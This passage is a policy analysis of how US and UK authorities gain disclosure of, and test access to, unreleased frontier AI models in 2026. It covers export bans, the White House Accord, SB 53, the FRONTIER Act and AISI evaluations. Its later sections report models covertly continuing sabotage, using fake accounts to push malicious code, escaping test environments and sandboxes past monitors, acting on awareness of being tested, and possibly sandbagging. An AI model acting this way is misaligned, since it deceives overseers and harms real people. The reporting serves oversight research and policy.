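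The best evidence that companies joined willingly is the timing of OpenAI's commitment. On 5 June, a week before the export ban, OpenAI said it would let federal agencies assess its frontier models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. Fear of such a ban can't easily explain that commitment. But agreeing to an assessment is different from agreeing to delay a launch, and OpenAI delayed its launch after the ban.

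Conner calls the export ban a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. This seems too strong as a legal claim, because Commerce acted under separate powers that the order did not change. But it is mostly right about how a developer must now plan a launch. After June, a company with a powerful closed model had to assume that a release against the government's wishes could mean losing the model.

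In some ways the framework is worse for developers than an ordinary licence. A licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal, and the framework has no public version of any of these. It is also weaker than a licence, because a company that released a model without asking would break no rule in the order. No developer seems to have tested this by openly refusing a request. The charge that the framework works like a licence rests mainly on two cases from one month, and it would be weaker if officials had let several later launches proceed without comment. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have no good way to find out whether that happened.

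The Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise the government to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Under Biden's order, developers had a legal duty to report but could launch whenever they liked. In 2026, OpenAI waited 13 days for permission to launch, even though developers no longer had a duty to report.

### Does the June episode give developers a reason to disclose less?

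The framework is probably not voluntary for a model that is about to go on sale. OpenAI consulted the government first, and for 13 days it could serve only selected partners. Anthropic had to withdraw models it was already selling, and for two weeks it could not serve even its trusted partners. If these are the two options, telling the government first looks less disruptive. The comparison is rough, though, because it is unclear how much Anthropic had told officials about Fable 5 before releasing it. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so officials might have been harder on it in any case.

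The incentive reverses for models used internally. The export ban named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but did not cover their successors. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls. Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently have used it while the ban still kept them from the older models.

If Anthropic had told Commerce about this successor in June, Commerce could have extended the ban to it, cutting off foreign researchers from the company's newest model. The institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals, so disclosure could have severely disrupted the company's research, while staying silent had no downside. The institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones,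 and notes that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model.

The institute proposes counting any model that matches or beats the company's previous best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The government could apply this rule through the voluntary framework or make it compulsory. It could also settle for regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of internal models. Any of these would close the gap in coverage. But the institute also praises the June export ban, and doesn't seem to notice that the prospect of another ban gives companies a strong reason to keep quiet. Under a voluntary version of the proposal, the government would be asking companies for information that might lead to half their research staff losing access.

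Developers also have a new reason not to disclose weak safeguards, because Commerce reportedly acted in response to a jailbreak. A company that finds a similar flaw in an unreleased model would now be tempted to fix it privately and report only the fix, or nothing. Yet such flaws are among the most useful things a developer can tell a government about, as CAISI and AISI's work on misuse filters showed.

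Companies have still made some disclosures despite this. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. By early December, AI companies had told officials about weaknesses they had found in internet cryptography. But the companies chose to make these disclosures, and outsiders can't count how often a company chose not to. Developers will most likely disclose products just before launch and hold back information about internal models, which matches what officials asked for in August.

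### The White House Accord

By September, the main worry in Washington had shifted from what customers might do with a model to what models were doing on their own. OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had since disclosed intrusions by its own. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four commitments:

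1. Companies adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), so that models don't hack into or enter systems they shouldn't.
2. The staff responsible for oversight have enough authority to make those controls work.
3. Outside evaluators assess the company.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews internal reports on the controls.

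Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed that the Accord was only a start, while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the work as done.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, now appeared on the list of signatories instead of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines from the White House's statement. The last column below shows who would learn something if the company met each deadline.

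| Deadline | Commitment | Who would learn something |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety | The company |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Everyone, but only about the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The company |
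| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | The board |

None of the published commitments requires a company to tell the government what an unreleased model can do, or even that one exists. The closest is the commitment to a plan for safety controls, but a company could announce that plan without mentioning any particular model. Companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The White House also didn't announce any requirement that auditors send their findings to an agency.

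The Accord has one advantage over the June order, which mostly doesn't cover internal models. The Accord's controls are meant to stop models from entering systems they shouldn't, and a model can enter such systems even when only the company's staff are using it. An auditor who took the commitment seriously would therefore have to examine internal models. The auditor's findings, however, would go to the company and its board.

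At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the recent cryptography discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The government could make that assessment because companies had voluntarily disclosed the discoveries, which neither the order nor the published Accord commitments required them to do.

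## What do US state laws and the bills in Congress require?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The June executive order and the White House Accord contain no similar requirement. But developers choose the schedule for these summaries, and they usually have to report an accident with an unreleased model only if it injures someone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would fix much of this, but it would also stop states from enforcing their own versions of these rules.

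### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

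A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and only they face the law's fines. Revenue is an awkward test for a law that is partly about unreleased models, because developers earn it mostly by releasing products. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, presumably earns very little, so it would not have to send California summaries of internal use, however capable its models became.

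Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident also has to involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
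- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps a human hacker write attack code doesn't clearly fit any of these, even though hacking is the only ability that Executive Order 14409 covers.

### What developers publish at release

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law lets the company set its own standards for each of these.

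When a frontier developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card published at the moment of release, so the state may get no advance warning.

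The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which includes trusted partners. Anthropic therefore probably had to publish a report when it gave Mythos Preview to its partners. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish a report every time it let CAISI test a model early.

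### The summaries of internal use

The law's most relevant duty for unreleased models requires a large developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The developer can instead choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and it doesn't need the office's approval.

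The word "any" means that a company that has not assessed a model has nothing to summarise, which is also the problem with the red-team clause in Biden's order. The framework reduces this problem somewhat, because the company must describe how it assesses internal use and then follow that description. But the law does not require a summary to name a model, describe its abilities or include test scores.

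If Anthropic had sent its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, the first one that could cover Mythos Preview would have been due on 31 March. That is five weeks after its staff got the first early version, on 24 February, and one week before the date on the public system card. If staff had got the model on 2 April instead, the summary could have waited until 30 June. Quarterly summaries are still better than nothing, particularly for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which would never need a transparency report if it stayed internal.

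It is less clear who would use the summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the secure portal through which developers submit them. The law restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, so the people at CAISI who could best interpret a summary may never see it.

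### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office's form asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days.

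The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. California's law and the federal FRONTIER Act list the same four kinds of incident, but the federal bill leaves out a few words that make a large difference.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
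| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |

If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of an unreleased model, the developer has no duty to tell California until someone is hurt. By then the warning is of little use, because nobody can get stolen weights back.

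In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment, exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have been injured, so the incident would count under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth row describes. Under the FRONTIER Act it would very likely count as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. Goryachev reports on a personal website that OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53 because of the incident.

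### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The law covers so few companies that it may be hard to make that report both informative and anonymous.

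The whistleblower rules are the law's main protection against a company that keeps quiet. They protect "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish these employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it can't use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

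An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

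The definition of a covered employee is narrow. An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day and notices that it is much better at hacking than the company has admitted may have no formal responsibility for risk, and so not be covered. The engineer would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects people who report violations of the law, but a dangerous capability may not violate any law.

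### Filings and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the state government knows how many reports California has received. The California Department of Technology is reviewing the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, including the 10^26 threshold, but not its definition of an incident. The department must send its recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It stopped taking public comments on 1 June, before the Hugging Face hack.

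The most specific public accusation comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, and concerns OpenAI's framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework, published in May, commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and giving it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

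OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That answer is reasonable for hacking, since Astra received the highest rating under the older framework, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI left out the assessment that would have been most informative after the Hugging Face hack.

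The fine for each violation is at most $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Three violations would cost OpenAI no more than $3 million, which is unlikely to change how it plans a launch. Companies also have a perverse incentive to promise very little in their frameworks, because that leaves them very little to violate. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

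California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted more forcefully against OpenAI through the courts. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November.

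The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deception and public nuisance. Both types of claim are much older than SB 53 and apply to all sorts of businesses. If the claims against OpenAI succeed, a developer could be liable for how it tests an unreleased model even where SB 53 required no report.

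### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Democrat Lori Trahan among the bill's five original cosponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from SB 53, but developers would send their reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

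| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports, and a public report on each new model at release |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, and summaries of internal use |
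| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The condition based on AI development spending is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. But the upper tiers also have a sales condition, so they would not cover a developer with huge spending and no sales. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

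The bill improves on SB 53 in several other ways. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it couldn't delay by calling its investigation unfinished. It would need the Under Secretary's agreement to send summaries of internal use less often than every three months. The bill also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop, which closes the gap for models that assist human hackers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a report filed 30 days late could cost the developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

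A developer that released a model confidentially, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview to selected partners, could postpone the public report for security reasons if it sent the report to the Under Secretary no later than the day the partners got the model. This seems a good compromise, though it doesn't require the developer to report to the government before the partners get the model.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowers, because it has no section on them. It may also be weaker on confidentiality. It expressly exempts the outside organisations' assessments from freedom-of-information requests, but not incident reports or summaries of internal use. To withhold those, Commerce would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

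### Auditors who report to the government

The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to share their findings with the government, which the White House Accord does not. Licensed assessors of very large developers would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. They would examine internal use as well as released models, and could ask for unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

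The assessors would also have to send an extra report when new information, "emergent model capabilities" or changes to a model invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Suppose an assessor approves a company's safeguards in March, and in May the company's staff start using a model that can get past them. The assessor would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary after concluding that the March finding no longer held. If it thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

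This is the closest thing in the bill to a duty to disclose a new capability before anything has gone wrong. But the deadline runs from when the assessor reaches a conclusion, and the developer may have known about the capability for weeks by then. The developer must give access "upon request", so an assessor that hasn't heard of the new model might not ask about it. The bill could fix this by requiring a very large developer to tell its assessor whenever a model beats the company's previous best on dangerous-capability tests.

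The bill would protect assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take on the work, because one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. The Under Secretary could revoke it if a developer the assessor had approved turned out not to be controlling the risk adequately.

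### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

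This procedure is much more orderly than what happened to Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to explain the danger, specify what would get the order lifted, and send a copy to Congress within three days. Commerce would normally have to publish final orders, with redactions. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before any other challenge could begin.

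The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June ban but might not have prevented it. Commerce could have argued that its worry about foreign military intelligence was an ordinary export-control concern, not a finding of imminent catastrophe. So a developer deciding how much to disclose would still have reason to fear an export ban.

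### Two proposals for mandatory testing

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, two other proposals from 2026 would require a developer to let the government test a model before release. Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would require access 45 days before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would require CAISI to test models but give it no power to block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

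If the 45-day rule had applied to Mythos Preview, and giving the model to partners had counted as a release, the government would have needed access by 21 February, three days before Anthropic's own staff got the first early version. Anthropic would have had to delay the partners' access or give the government an unfinished model. A delay of a few days would hardly matter, but a finished model might differ a good deal from the one the government had spent most of its time testing. A long wait also delays defenders who could be using the model to fix their software. But thorough tests take time, and a government that learns something alarming needs time to act on it before release.

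OpenAI's version would prevent an indefinite delay by letting a developer know in advance the longest it might have to wait before launching. OpenAI did not know this when it held back GPT-5.6. The obvious weakness is that a developer would benefit if CAISI were short of staff. If the agency could finish only half its tests by the deadline, the other half of the models could launch by default, and developers would have little reason to help it go faster. The proposal would work better if developers had to hand over their own test results on the first day, so that the government would have those results even if CAISI missed the deadline.

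The lack of a blocking power is easier to defend. The government would learn what the model could do, and a separate law, such as the FRONTIER Act with its emergency orders, could determine when it may act on that knowledge. Together, the two measures would give developers a fixed testing period and a published standard for restricting a model, neither of which they have under the current secret framework.

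### Would federal law replace the state duties?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the preemption in the July bill has no end date.

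California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new", but this would probably fail, given the word "enforce" and the sponsors' stated purpose. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. Its whistleblower protections are more likely to survive, because they concern disclosures by employees and section 9 concerns disclosures by the developer. Bonta's lawsuit might also survive, at least in part, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers.

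In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and summaries of internal use, and could sue developers over violations. The federal reports might be more useful to California than its own summaries, because the federal definition of an incident is broader.

The bill handles the transition from state to federal duties badly, though. Section 9 would take effect on the day the bill became law. Commerce would then have 180 days to set up the system for receiving incident reports and internal-use summaries, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework. For up to six months, a developer that lost control of an unreleased model might have no specific duty to report it to anyone, unless lives were in imminent danger. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

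None of these federal bills is about to become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would impose transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit requirements on developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Opponents blocked Warner's bill on 29 September, the day companies signed the Accord. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. Until a federal law passes, California's duties stay in force, and New York's begin on 1 January.

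## What does the UK AI Security Institute see, and on what terms?

AISI has tested American models before release since 2024, often in versions the public never gets. No British law entitles officials to see an unreleased AI model, so AISI can do this only while the companies agree. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two of them to hold back.

### From Bletchley to the memoranda

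The arrangement began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments accepted a role in testing the next generation of models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that month. On 1 April 2024 they agreed on a partnership between the institutes, which the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises.

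Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its deployment in June 2024. That December, AISI published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which it had conducted jointly with the US institute. By then, the US institute had signed its own agreements with both companies, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US institute is now called CAISI, and the UK institute took its present name in February 2025.

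That same month, Anthropic's chief executive and the British technology secretary signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which the UK government published. It is mostly about using AI in public services and science. Only one sentence mentions AISI, and it commits the two sides to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum doesn't specify what would trigger disclosure, the deadline for it or what must be disclosed, and it is "voluntary, not legally binding".

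The memorandum is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so there may be separate contracts that the public can't see, for example on confidentiality. The government also has memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to an online summary by Longterm Wiki, DeepMind's expanded partnership covers evaluations, red-teaming and shared methods for assessing risk, but the summary doesn't specify which models AISI gets or how early.

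In July 2024 the British government said it would introduce legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but more than two years later AISI was still relying on those developers' consent.

### What the testers get

Ordinary customers use a model through the company's misuse filters. A government that tested the model only in this way would learn how well the model and its filters work together, but not what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past the filters.

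AISI has sometimes had much deeper access. In 2025 it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web. The law firm Burges Salmon lists what the testers received:

- "helpful-only" versions of the models, without the usual safeguards
- the written reasoning of the safety monitor, an AI system that checks conversations for misuse
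- live signals from the filters
- sustained contact with OpenAI

The monitor's reasoning is particularly useful because testers can see which part of a request looked suspicious and change it, rather than guess what caused a refusal. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and in response OpenAI changed its products, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent for a different weakness. It combined ordinary software flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and could, under certain conditions, take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

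AISI also tests how models tend to behave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, though the snapshot and another Claude model often refused to take part in safety research. Because the setting imitates internal use, tests like this give a government some evidence about a risk that US disclosure rules barely cover.

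The Anthropic memorandum doesn't specify how long AISI gets with a model, or whether the company can object to what AISI publishes. AISI publishes a good deal, sometimes without naming the developer. Its results from December 2026 include a model code-named Derwent. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that AISI has not disclosed whose model it is. This looks like a reasonable compromise for a model that is probably unreleased, because the public learns that the model exists without learning who built it.

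### Mythos Preview, before and after

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave it to partners. Anthropic published the system card six weeks after its own staff got the first early version, so AISI probably had much less than six weeks to test it.

Part of the test used two "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack. After publishing its first results, AISI received a newer snapshot of the same model, which did better. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the new snapshot completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

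Because ten attempts is a small sample, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. For a security agency, though, the most important finding is that the model succeeded at all.

AISI published these results in mid-May, about five weeks after the date on the system card. An official relying on the earlier test would have thought the harder range was still beyond the model. A law requiring a single test before release would have missed the change. Anthropic provided the newer snapshot without a law requiring it to.

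AISI also tested whether Mythos Preview would continue sabotage that was already under way, by giving it a work history that included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about it privately while presenting its work as harmless, compared with between 5% and 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI was unsure what caused the difference. A tester who couldn't read the model's reasoning would have had trouble noticing the sabotage.

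### The test that reached real people

Deep access also creates risks. AISI used to test hacking ability with some safety filters off and the open internet available, to find out what an attacker could do (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems.

The model, Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

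AISI reported the incident publicly a week later and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A company that gives a tester a model that has no safeguards is trusting the tester's security as well as its own. This is a legitimate reason to ask questions before granting access, and it would still apply if the tester had a legal right of access.

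### Models that suspect a test

Access is less useful if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's own audits came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

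These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026) that criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism seems fair, because how far a clean test result can be trusted depends on the size of that effect.

Suppose a model sabotages half its tasks unless it suspects a test, in which case it sabotages none. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, testers will see sabotage in only 2% of them. In a test of 43 runs, they would have about a 42% chance of seeing none. This is close to a worst case, since most models that wonder about a test probably don't change their behaviour so completely. But a government that knows only the 96% figure can't tell how close the model is to that worst case.

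In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. This seems right, since the people in the July incident were real.

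Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but according to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from improved training or from the models recognising that they were being tested. A developer and a government tester can apparently disagree about whether a newer model is safer even when they have much the same results.

Tests of ability are less affected. A model that gets through a cyber range has the ability to do so, whatever it believes about the range, though a model that fails could in principle be underperforming on purpose.

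AISI also depends on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less revealing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-deployment tests to track how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. They found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网.

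In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts and Derwent in 32%, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

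These results make the terms of access more important. Anthropic got its 43% figure by examining the model's internal activity, which nobody can do just by sending it questions and reading its answers. As models write down less of their thinking, AISI will probably need access to the models' internals to learn as much as it does now.

### The White House asks to go first

In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first time the company had left AISI out.

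On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises that report, in which a senior official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

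US officials gave two reasons. One was that "they're American companies", a phrase that Stan (2026) also quotes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The other was that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

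The security reason makes sense for a model that is still secret but is weak for one already on sale. From 22 September, AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer. It stood to lose access before launch and access to the versions without safeguards, which are the main reasons to have an agreement.

The official's description of a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Mythos Preview, unless US agencies had gone first then too. The policy might explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, but so might the July incident. AISI's highest-risk hacking tests were still on hold in early September, so Anthropic had less to gain from submitting a model that month.

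On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news from Reuters, which had received no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI's December results support the Telegraph's account, because they cover a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

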